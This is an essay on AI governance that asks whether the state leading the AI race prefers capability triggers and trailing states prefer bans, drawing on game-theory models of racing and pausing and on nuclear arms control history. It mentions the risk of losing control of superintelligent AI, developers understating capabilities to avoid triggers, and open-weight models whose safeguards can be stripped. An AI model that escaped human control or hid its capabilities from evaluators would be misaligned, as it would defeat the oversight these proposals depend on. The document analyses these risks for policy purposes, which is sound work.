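# How a State's Position in the AI Race Shapes Its Preference for Bans or Capability Triggers

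## Bans, capability triggers and the claim about leading and trailing states

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. Some are aiming for superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all cognitive work. Many researchers warn that it could lead to a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Governments that want to limit this danger have two broad options: ban a kind of AI until there is good reason to think it safe, or allow development until a system shows a dangerous ability and then require it to stop.

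A common claim is that the leading state in the AI race resists bans but accepts a capability trigger, a halt whose conditions it expects to control, while trailing states favour bans because a ban stops the gap from growing. The leading state is the one whose developers have the most capable systems or will probably reach the next level first, which today is the US. Trailing states are all the others, from China to countries with no frontier developer. Whether the claim is right depends a good deal on how the rule works and what each state expects without it.

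### Prohibitions and capability triggers

Under a prohibition, nobody may build a certain kind of AI until a stated condition holds. The best-known proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on risks from AI, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the retired US admiral Mike Mullen and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would therefore still allow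 today's models and a good deal of progress beyond them.

One signatory, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in the same announcement that the proposal "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes any prohibition that can be lifted once conditions are met, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the technology.

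Under a capability trigger, development continues until a system shows a specified capability, at which point developers must halt or meet some other requirement. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to stop development. When nobody can yet tell whether a system is dangerous, a trigger therefore allows work that a ban would stop.

One example is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety organised and launched in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Tsinghua University professor Andrew Yao, urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Some of the organisers' sample lines concern uses of AI, such as delegating a nuclear launch to a machine. Others concern what a system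 can do, and one would forbid the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". This is a mild capability trigger, because a company may develop such an agent but must keep it contained once it can cause that disruption. A stricter trigger would stop training at the same point. The organisers endorse no particular line and leave the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues".

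### What decides whom a trigger favours

How a capability trigger is defined matters more than the principle behind it. Someone has to name the capability, run the test, declare that the line has been crossed and decide what ends the halt, and a state that controls all four steps has little to fear from the rule.

The choice of capability for a trigger matters because the gap between US and Chinese models varies by field. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier overall. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the model nearly matched the top US models in mathematics but lagged in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development. By late October, a newer DeepSeek model ranked second in the world on Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity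 index, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). A trigger based on hacking ability might now apply to both countries at nearly the same time. A threshold on the computation used in training, which is often a proxy for capability, would probably affect the US first because US companies have far more chips.

The same DeepSeek model shows why it matters who runs the test. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek presented V4 as roughly level with the US models of the day, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports a more modest claim by the company, that V4 was comparable to GPT-5.2 and three to six months behind the best models. If a trigger had been set at GPT-5.2's level, V4 would have reached it by the developer's figures but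 not by the US government's. A trigger would also give companies, which now publish scores to look strong, a reason to understate their models' abilities, so a regime that relied on developers' own results would be easy to cheat. Governments have begun to test rivals' models themselves. In July 2026, while the Chinese company Moonshot AI was preparing to publish the weights of its Kimi K3 (the numbers that make up a trained model), British and American officials tested the model's hacking skills. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the latest frontier models.

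Parties can agree on a test result and still disagree about whether a system has crossed the line. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described the newest open-weight model from Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly called Zhipu. An American developer had reported that the model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, a US model that its maker had withheld from general release as too dangerous. Anyone can download the Z.ai model's weights and remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Z.ai also signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Whether its model crossed the sample line on cyberoffensive agents depends on whether a system that writes exploits counts as one "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure", and a US congressional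 committee and a Chinese developer are unlikely to agree on that.

A halt under a capability trigger could end after a fixed period, when the developer repairs the fault, when a national agency is satisfied, or when an international body votes to end it. A leading state that certifies its own systems will soon resume development. If every party must agree to end the halt, each trailing state has a veto, and once the trigger is met it differs little from a ban. The Statement on Superintelligence similarly does not specify whose scientists must agree or which country's public must consent. The poll that the Institute published with it covered only Americans; 64% of respondents opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

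### How a limit changes the gap

Suppose the leading state's best AI scores 100 on some capability scale and the trailing state's scores 70, and both gain 10 points a month. The capability gap is 30 points, or three months of progress.

A ban today fixes the gap at 30 for as long as the ban lasts. A common cap at 130 closes the gap after six months, because the leader reaches the cap after three months and has to wait for the trailing state to catch up. Now suppose the leader may pass 130 as soon as it is satisfied with its own tests, while the trailing state has to stop there because it lacks a certificate that the leader will accept. The gap then stays at 30 for six months and grows by 10 points a month after that.

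| Rule (invented numbers) | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 130 against 100, gap 30 | 160 against 130, gap 30 | 220 against 190, gap 30 |
| Ban today | 100 against 70, gap 30 | 100 against 70, gap 30 | 100 against 70, gap 30 |
| Common cap at 130 | 130 against 100, gap 30 | 130 against 130, gap 0 | 130 against 130, gap 0 |
| Cap at 130 that only the leader may pass | 130 against 100, gap 30 | 160 against 130, gap 30 | 220 against 130, gap 90 |

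The gap widens because only the leading state may pass the cap based on its own tests. If the trailing state may do so too, the cap changes nothing and the gap stays at 30.

Equal speeds are a simplification, and a trailing state will care most about the speeds it expects. If it gains only 5 points a month to the leader's 10, it will be 90 points behind after a year without any limit, so a ban that holds the gap at 30 leaves it better off. If it gains 15 a month, it will draw level after six months and lead by 30 after twelve, which a ban would prevent. A freeze therefore helps a trailing state that expects to fall further behind but hurts one that expects to catch up. A leader that sees its rival closing in also has some reason to want a freeze.

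The comparison so far is between a ban and no rule. If the choice is between a ban and a common cap, a trailing state that cared only about the gap should prefer the cap, since even at 5 points a month it would reach 130 within the year. It has reason to ask for a ban instead if it doubts that the leader will stop at the cap. A ban on superintelligence also differs from an immediate ban because it leaves room to advance below the boundary. On this scale it works much like a common cap set above both states, and the trailing state could use the time to catch up.

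The arithmetic also leaves out danger and profit. A leader that stops at 100 keeps its full lead but gives up whatever it hoped to gain above 100, which may be reason enough to oppose the ban.

### Where states stand in late 2026

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, US developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

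Estimates for 2026 differ on the size of the gap and even on whether it is growing or shrinking. CAISI found it widening in the spring. For open-weight models, the UK's AI Security Institute found it narrowing to four to seven months, from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence for a performance gap of about 3% in the autumn, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. China Daily is state-owned and has an obvious interest in the story, but the figures come from outside the paper. They are hard to reconcile with Stanford University's estimate, cited in the same article, of 2.7% as early as March, so the percentages must depend on which tests are included. 박 reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on Artificial Analysis's general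 index in October, three points behind the best US model.

The House committees concluded in November that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. A week later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months, citing US export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

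There is much less room for dispute about computing power. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Counted by owner, Chinese companies held just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, a share that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* describes as shrinking. The ownership figure is probably too low because it omits smuggled chips, which make up roughly a third of China's compute by Epoch AI's median estimate. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the US chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

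China's expected position depends on the measure used. It is catching up if judged by recent models, so a freeze would hurt it, but it may fall further behind if judged by chips, in which case a freeze would help it.

Europe is more clearly behind, at least in compute. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, puts the European Union below 5% of global frontier compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects a European share of about 5% in 2031, with around 11% for the rest of the world outside the US and China. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in supercomputing, had marginal roles in AI clusters by May 2025, according to Epoch AI. Models are harder to compare. Large 4, from the French company Mistral, passed none of its attempts on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work. But two leading Chinese models also scored zero and the best US model scored 10.8%, so the results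 are weak evidence of who is second or third.

A state that trails in AI can still have leverage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. An essay from the research organisation Forethought proposes a strategy based on such assets for middle powers, meaning states with diplomatic or economic weight that cannot compete at the frontier alone. According to the essay, superintelligence will probably come from US companies and, by default, leave these countries far behind. The essay recommends that they demand a pause if the US seems on track for total dominance, though the US may refuse because it would give up a lot by pausing if the technical risk turns out to be low. Their bargaining power shrinks as the US pulls ahead, which gives them a reason to ask early.

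### Four predictions

The claim about leading and trailing states comes down to four predictions:

1. Leading states oppose prohibitions.
2. Leading states accept capability triggers that they expect to control.
3. Trailing states support prohibitions.
4. A state's preference shifts when its expected position shifts.

The useful evidence for testing these claims is how states respond to limits that would apply to all of them, because much US opposition to bans concerns a ban that the US would adopt alone. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes as typical of the objection. A government could accept that argument and still sign a ban that also bound China.

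The US is also the only leading state, so anything peculiar to it, from its party politics to the wealth of its AI companies, will look like an effect of being ahead. The prediction about shifting preferences is therefore the most informative of the four, because it compares a state with itself. Older technologies are worth studying for the same reason, since other countries have led in those. China's position can be made to fit the claim whatever it is. If China backs a ban, one can say that it expects to fall behind, and if it resists one, that it expects to catch up. Testing the claim on China therefore requires evidence of its expectations that is independent of the position it takes.

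### Rival explanations

Beliefs about risk could explain most of a state's preference between bans and capability triggers. A government that thinks superintelligence might kill everyone has reason to want it stopped, whether its state leads or trails. Roussel and colleagues argue from a formal model that a moratorium is in states' self-interest once they consider losing control bad enough. If a leading state came to favour a ban after a frightening accident, with its lead intact, its beliefs rather than its position would explain the change.

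A state that refuses foreign inspectors on grounds of sovereignty will object to both bans and triggers, because both need outsiders to check data centres. It may still accept a trigger that it administers itself, which looks the same as a leading state's preference for rules it controls. The behaviour of trailing states should help distinguish the two motives. If they also insist on doing their own testing, the wish for control has little to do with being ahead.

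Ministers may resist a ban to protect particular domestic businesses, however far their country is from the frontier. Even a country that is far behind may have one ambitious AI company, or chip factories and data centres that depend on the AI boom.

Dependence on an ally can also discourage a trailing state from supporting a ban. Middle powers need access to American models, and Forethought advises them to support US foreign policy and make sure they get continued access in return. Position in the race still matters here, but a government that follows this advice may stay quiet about a ban that would benefit it, when the claim predicts that it would support one.

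Finally, a state with no frontier developer gives up little by voting for a ban on frontier AI, so it may do so to please voters or look responsible, not because it trails the leading states. The same doubt applies to declarations such as the September 2026 call by heads of government. Support is stronger evidence of a state's preference when the rule would restrict the state itself, for example by covering its own data centres, its chip exports or a company it hopes will catch up.

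## What game theory predicts for leaders and laggards

Game theory studies how players choose when the result for each also depends on what the others do. Several researchers have applied it to the AI race, and their models help check whether a purely self-interested leading state would oppose a ban. The models also cover the trailing state, usually called the laggard. Their results conflict, largely because the models rest on different assumptions about what happens to the lead during a pause.

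### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that several later ones build on. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so taking more care slows a team down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a team that wins with a safety of 0.7 has a 70% chance of building a working AI and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everybody. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between them, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

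Suppose two teams both know the gap between them, Δ. If the leader works at safety s, the other team can overtake it by dropping to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the other team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the share of the value a team loses when its rival wins. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, and a leader that is any more careful than that will lose the race. With e = 1, a lead of 0.9 allows a safety of 0.9, which leaves a 10% risk of disaster, while a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% risk. The danger is therefore greatest when the race is close, because even a responsible leader has to reduce safety to win.

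In this model, someone always builds the AI, so the model can't represent a ban. It also doesn't allow a disaster to be worse than defeat by a bitter enemy, which is a strange limit if the disaster might be human extinction.

### The choice between racing and pausing

Roussel and colleagues dropped both restrictions. Two states each make one choice, to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and five quantities decide the result:

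- Δ, the capability gap, combines the leader's advantages in computing power, research and economic size. At parity it is 0.
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of losing control of the AI, on the same scale. C = 2 means a loss twice as large as the gain from winning safely.
- σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When it is small, even a slight lead nearly decides the race.
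- s is the safety of a state that races. Roussel and colleagues set it at 0.85, which gives the winner a 15% chance of losing control. A state that pauses has a safety of 1 and runs no risk.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A state that races while the other pauses gains 0.15 on its rival, exactly the safety it has given up.

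A state's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the value of winning, plus its chance of losing times the value of losing, with the winner's safety setting the risk of catastrophe in each case. Comparing the payoffs from racing and pausing gives two thresholds for each state. Write q for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B for (1 − s)/σ. A state will join a pause that its rival is already keeping if

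C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1,

and it will pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Both thresholds rise with q, so a state whose rival is more likely to win must fear catastrophe more before it will hold back.

Four outcomes are possible. In what Roussel and colleagues call safe harmony, C is high enough that both states pause. In trust, each state pauses if it is sure the other will, and otherwise races. In subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In preemption, both race, even if both expect it to end badly.

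### A worked example

Take W = 1, so that the winner gets everything, and σ = 0.1. The formulas then give these thresholds for C:

| Capability gap | Leader joins a pause | Leader pauses alone | Laggard joins a pause | Laggard pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (parity) | 1.59 | 8.86 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 4.31 | 2.79 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | any positive C | 1.35 | 3.56 | 16.4 |

At parity, the two states have the same thresholds. Both race if C is below 1.59, and the outcome depends on trust if C is between 1.59 and 8.86. As the gap widens, the leader's thresholds fall and the laggard's rise. At a gap of 0.2, the leader will join a pause at any positive C, but the laggard will join only if C is at least 3.56.

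With C = 2 at that gap, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races whatever the leader does. The payoffs show why (the leader's comes first):

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

If both pause, the leader wins 88% of the time. If only the laggard races, the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05 and the leader's chance of winning falls to 62%. The leader could restore its 88% by racing too, but then whoever won would have a 15% chance of losing control. If the leader pauses instead, the risk of catastrophe falls to about 6%, because a catastrophe can then happen only if the laggard wins. At C = 2, that reduction in risk is worth the leader's lower chance of winning. For the laggard, racing is worth the added risk because it raises its chance of winning from 12% under a mutual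 pause to 38% against a leader that pauses.

The laggard has less at stake if the winner takes only part of the prize. With W = 0.7, it will join a pause once C reaches about 2.2. Doubling the uncertainty has a larger effect, lowering the laggard's threshold to 1.6, because a state that doubts whether superintelligence is possible expects to gain less from a sprint.

### What a pause does to the lead

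In these results, the leader willingly pauses and the laggard defects, which is the reverse of the common claim. This is because a pause in the model means that the states keep developing AI with full precautions until one of them wins, with odds that depend on the size of the lead. A pause therefore preserves the lead and stops the laggard from skipping precautions to move faster, which is its only way to catch up.

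The thresholds measure whether a state would keep to an unenforced pause, not whether it would vote for an enforced one. In the table of payoffs, both states do better if both pause than if both race (0.88 against 0.45 for the leader, 0.12 against −0.20 for the laggard). This ranking holds under the payoff formula for any gap and any positive C, because a mutual race leaves the odds unchanged and adds a 15% risk. Both states should therefore sign an enforceable ban if the alternative is an open race. The laggard has reason to hold out only if it expects the leader to pause anyway.

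A philosophy teacher's online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, assumes instead that neither side gains or loses if neither builds superintelligence. If that outcome counts as 0, a victory as 1, a defeat as −1 and a catastrophe as −2, and the leader's 88% chance and the 15% risk stay the same, a mutual race is worth about 0.35 to the leader and −0.95 to the laggard. The leader therefore prefers the race and the laggard prefers the ban, as is commonly claimed. The leader would prefer the ban only if a catastrophe were more than about 4.3 times as bad as a defeat.

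Position also affects different things in the two models. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states want a pause, and position determines who would break it. In the essay, position determines who wants a pause but doesn't change the temptation to break one, because a state that builds alone is sure to get there first. With the numbers above, either state would gain 0.55 by cheating on a pause that the other was keeping.

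Which assumption is more accurate depends on how long a ban would last. A leading government that expected scientists to reach the agreement that the Statement on Superintelligence requires within a few years, and expected to keep its lead until then, would be in roughly the position that Roussel and colleagues describe. If it thought the scientists would never agree, it would expect to lose the whole prize under a ban, and the essay's assumption fits better. Two leaders with the same lead and the same fear of catastrophe could therefore disagree about a ban because they expected it to last for different lengths of time.

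### How far to trust the result

The result depends heavily on the 15% risk assigned to racing, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction or a permanent loss of human control. If racing carried a 5% risk instead, the laggard's threshold at a gap of 0.2 would rise from 3.56 to about 5.9. The lower risk would also reduce the speed gained from racing, but the added safety has the larger effect.

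C is even harder to estimate. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of it are rising, citing open letters, American polls, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI safety, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries warned of catastrophic risks. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show whether any government's C is closer to 1 or to 4. At a gap of 0.2, that difference determines whether the laggard joins a pause.

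With only two players, the model also leaves out most of the world. A country with no frontier developer has almost no chance of winning, yet the formula still requires a C of about 4.2 before it will join a pause. This is an artefact of treating research as free. Racing would multiply the country's tiny chance more than fourfold, and with no research costs, even that small gain is a reason to race. Any realistic cost would push such a country towards staying out. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe, also finds that a laggard with low capability is less reckless, and holds off using the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Subversion is therefore a more plausible worry about China than about Europe or the Global South.

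### What a trigger would change

Neither model includes a capability trigger. Roussel and colleagues leave a third option to future work, in which a state keeps developing but puts more effort into safety. They guess that this would be rational only in a narrow "Goldilocks-zone". Their formulas still support some inferences about triggers, because a trigger in effect postpones the pause to a time when the values in the formulas may have changed.

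The gap between the two states may close before a capability trigger takes effect. At C = 2 and a gap of 0.2, an immediate ban fails because the laggard races. Suppose instead that both states may advance to a common cap and the laggard catches up before the halt begins. Each state will then keep to the halt if C is above 1.59 and it trusts the other to do the same, so a trigger could restrain a laggard that would have broken the ban. But the leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 50% when the laggard catches up. On these assumptions, the leader should prefer the early ban to the trigger, which is again the opposite of the common claim.

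States would probably also know more about how to build superintelligence by then. If σ has fallen to 0.05, the threshold at parity rises to about 2.17, so C = 2 is no longer enough to sustain the halt. But a system that had just shown a dangerous ability might frighten governments into raising their estimate of C. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

A trigger that the leader controls lets it resume based on its own tests. With a lead of 0.2, that right is worth nothing to the leader, because it wants to pause whenever the laggard does. At parity, the right has some value if C is low. At C = 1, racing against a paused rival is worth 0.57 and pausing is worth 0.50. If a mutual halt brings nobody anything, as the essay assumes, the right to carry on alone is worth a great deal. So the prediction that leaders accept triggers they control makes most sense for a leader that is barely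 ahead, or for one that expects to lose the prize under an ordinary halt.

### Distance from the goal

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on timing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two identical countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

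Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, they face a coordination game, where mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the dividing line is c = 1.6. No country holds back alone in this model, because it incurs c anyway once its rival accelerates.

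Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the race to superintelligence. They argue that the US might race because it believes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, but that these same beliefs make a race extremely dangerous. One danger they list is war between great powers, since a rival might well fight to prevent a decisive advantage. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is the better choice for a state that can count on the other side to cooperate. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner took the opposite view in 2024, arguing in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* that any arms control in a tight race would be extremely unstable because breaking out of it is too easy. Part of this disagreement is about verification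 rather than preferences. Abraham and colleagues themselves find that a country that expects its rival to accelerate will always accelerate too, so each needs some way to check on the other.

In a second version of their model the countries keep investing round after round. AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p, and in that case each country collects an interim return on its ordinary AI work. If the countries stick to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

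[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < the interim return from restraint minus the interim return from accelerating alone.

With the numbers above and c = 1, the middle bracket is 0.6. Restraint must yield 0.6 more per round than accelerating if AGI has an even chance of arriving each round, but only 0.07 more if the chance is one in ten.

Restraint is therefore easiest to sustain while AGI still looks far off, which counts against a trigger set close to it. By the time such a trigger took effect, AGI would be near and interim returns would matter little. But a trigger would let both countries keep collecting those returns until then, which any state with a large AI industry has reason to like, whether it leads or trails. The model assumes the two countries are identical, so it cannot separate the effect of being ahead from the effect of having an industry to protect.

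### Paying the laggard to stay out

In *The IAEA Solution*, a draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a bargain in which only the laggard stops its research, and the leader shares technology in return. The leader continues towards "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race.

In each period, a state that does research pays for it and may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that hurts both sides. Any discovery could turn out to be the decisive one. Under the bargain, the leader hands over one older discovery for each new one it makes, so the gap stays constant. If either side breaks the bargain, both race from then on.

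When ordinary AI advances bring small benefits, a laggard far enough behind will always accept the deal or drop out without one. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. When the benefits are larger, the laggard gains from doing research however far behind it is, and the leader will make a deal only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat. In Stafford and Trager's worked case, a laggard one discovery behind refuses the deal because it has a good chance of winning. Both sides accept at a gap of two. At three or more, the leader refuses because it will probably win anyway. If the benefits are larger still, a race is unavoidable at any gap.

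Higher stakes can make a deal easier to sustain. In Stafford and Trager's worked case, a state loses 4 per period if it loses the race and gains 1 if it wins. When they reduced the loss to 1, the deal collapsed at every gap, because the leader no longer feared defeat enough to share anything. Roussel and colleagues find that a larger prize makes a pause harder to keep, because it tempts the laggard. The results differ because Stafford and Trager's leader can offer the laggard something.

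A deal in which the leader pays the laggard cash not to race can fail because the gap between them keeps growing. Eventually the laggard falls so far behind that it could no longer race effectively, and the leader stops paying. The laggard expects this and would rather break the deal shortly before that point, so the leader would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier stage, and in such cases the two never make a deal. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has to keep its word. For some values of the model's parameters, the bargain holds even when the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is secretly doing research.

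Stafford and Trager take the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their precedent. For AI, their result suggests that a laggard's position matters less than what the leader will offer in return for its restraint. The US would have more reason to compensate China than to compensate a country with no chance of building frontier AI, unless it feared accidents in that country. In the model, fear of accidents can justify sharing across any gap. Countries unlikely to get such an offer may only be able to ask for a rule that also binds the leader.

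### What rivals know about each other

A capability trigger requires tests, and states can learn from them how close their rivals are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that knowledge can increase the risk of disaster. For two bitterly hostile teams whose capabilities may fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows both. The extra danger comes from pairs that discover they are nearly level.

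*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the highest score always wins and adds a measure of decisiveness. In a decisive race a small lead almost guarantees victory, while in an indecisive one luck matters more. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and drop their precautions if they are close. The loss of precautions outweighs the reduced competition only when the race is highly decisive, so in less decisive races states are safer knowing each other's capabilities.

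The paper illustrates this with two Cold War cases. In the 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without offering proof, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The US therefore rushed to build its own, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, showed the US that it was narrowly behind, and it hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. These hand-picked examples do little to test the theory, but they show that both effects are possible.

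Publishing test results for a capability trigger might calm a race between the US and a distant follower. But if the results showed that China had nearly caught up, and both governments thought a small lead would be decisive, publishing them could increase the danger before the trigger was reached. Results could also be out of date. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which companies' internal capabilities become visible only after a delay, because developers deploy systems later than they build them. If only released models were tested, the results would then reflect an earlier gap between states, not the current one.

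### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

The models so far assign each state a position and derive its preferences from it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on the upheavals that superintelligence might bring, considers when states should make agreements and concludes that some are possible only while nobody knows who will end up with power. It calls this uncertainty a veil of ignorance.

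Suppose a state has a 20% chance of winning the race and, with it, control of everything. It could instead agree with its rival that the winner will leave the loser 20% of power and resources. The essay argues that states value a guaranteed 20% more than a 20% chance of 100%. It argues that a leader, likewise, should prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing.

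Both sides gain from an agreement to share the prize in proportion to their chances of winning if each additional slice is worth less than the one before. Suppose the value of a share is its square root. For a laggard with a 20% chance of winning, a sure 20% share is worth 0.45, while gambling on the whole prize is worth 0.20. For a leader with an 80% chance, the figures are 0.89 and 0.80, so the laggard gains more from the agreement. When the leader's chance reaches 99%, a sure 99% share is worth 0.995 and the gamble 0.99, so the leader has almost nothing to gain by agreeing. After it has won, sharing is a pure loss. A leader that is pulling ahead should therefore become less and less willing to bind itself, which supports the prediction that preferences shift with expected position.

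The argument fails for a government that cares mainly about being the most powerful. If a laggard values only the larger share of power, it might as well gamble. The winner would also have to keep its promise once it no longer needs the loser. According to the essay, making that promise credible would be very hard, though AI itself might help.

The essay also proposes that states agree in advance on a "trigger point" for the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. One candidate is the point at which AI does half the work of machine learning researchers. Such an agreement can take advantage of the veil, because states can sign it before they know who will win. But they would have to honour it later, when one of them might be clearly ahead. An immediate ban would require the leader to stop while it was still unsure of winning.

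## Leaders and laggards in nuclear and naval arms control

Governments faced a similar choice over battleships in the 1920s and over atomic bombs after 1945. These cases are useful because the leader was not always the US and some leaders and laggards later changed places. None of the agreements contained a capability trigger like those campaigners now propose for AI. The nearest equivalent is a staged limit, under which the leader gives up its weapons only after other states meet certain conditions.

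### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

At the start of 1946 only the US had atomic bombs. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers had just agreed that the UN should set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful. The Soviets insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on security questions. Most UN members sided with the Americans, but the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, as the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains.

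On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for an International Atomic Development Authority that would take charge of the world's uranium, run every dangerous plant, and license and inspect the rest. The US would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and share its know-how, but only once this system was working and violators were sure to be punished. Baruch had no faith in a treaty "merely outlawing possession or use of the atomic bomb" because simple renunciation had failed before (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

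Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with the ban first and control afterwards.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's draft convention |
|---|---|---|
| First step | An international authority takes control of uranium and dangerous plants | All parties promise never to make or use atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | The US disposes of them once control is working | Their owners destroy them within three months |
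| Inspection | Inspectors have free access | None in the draft; a UN committee would oversee compliance later |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | National laws, plus Security Council action subject to the veto |

Gromyko defended this order for years. In the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), he argued that it made no sense to set up controls before states had decided what they were for, and that their only proper purpose was to enforce a ban. He also thought the Americans overemphasized inspection. According to a news report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*, he told a UN committee in July 1946 that no inspection could guarantee peace.

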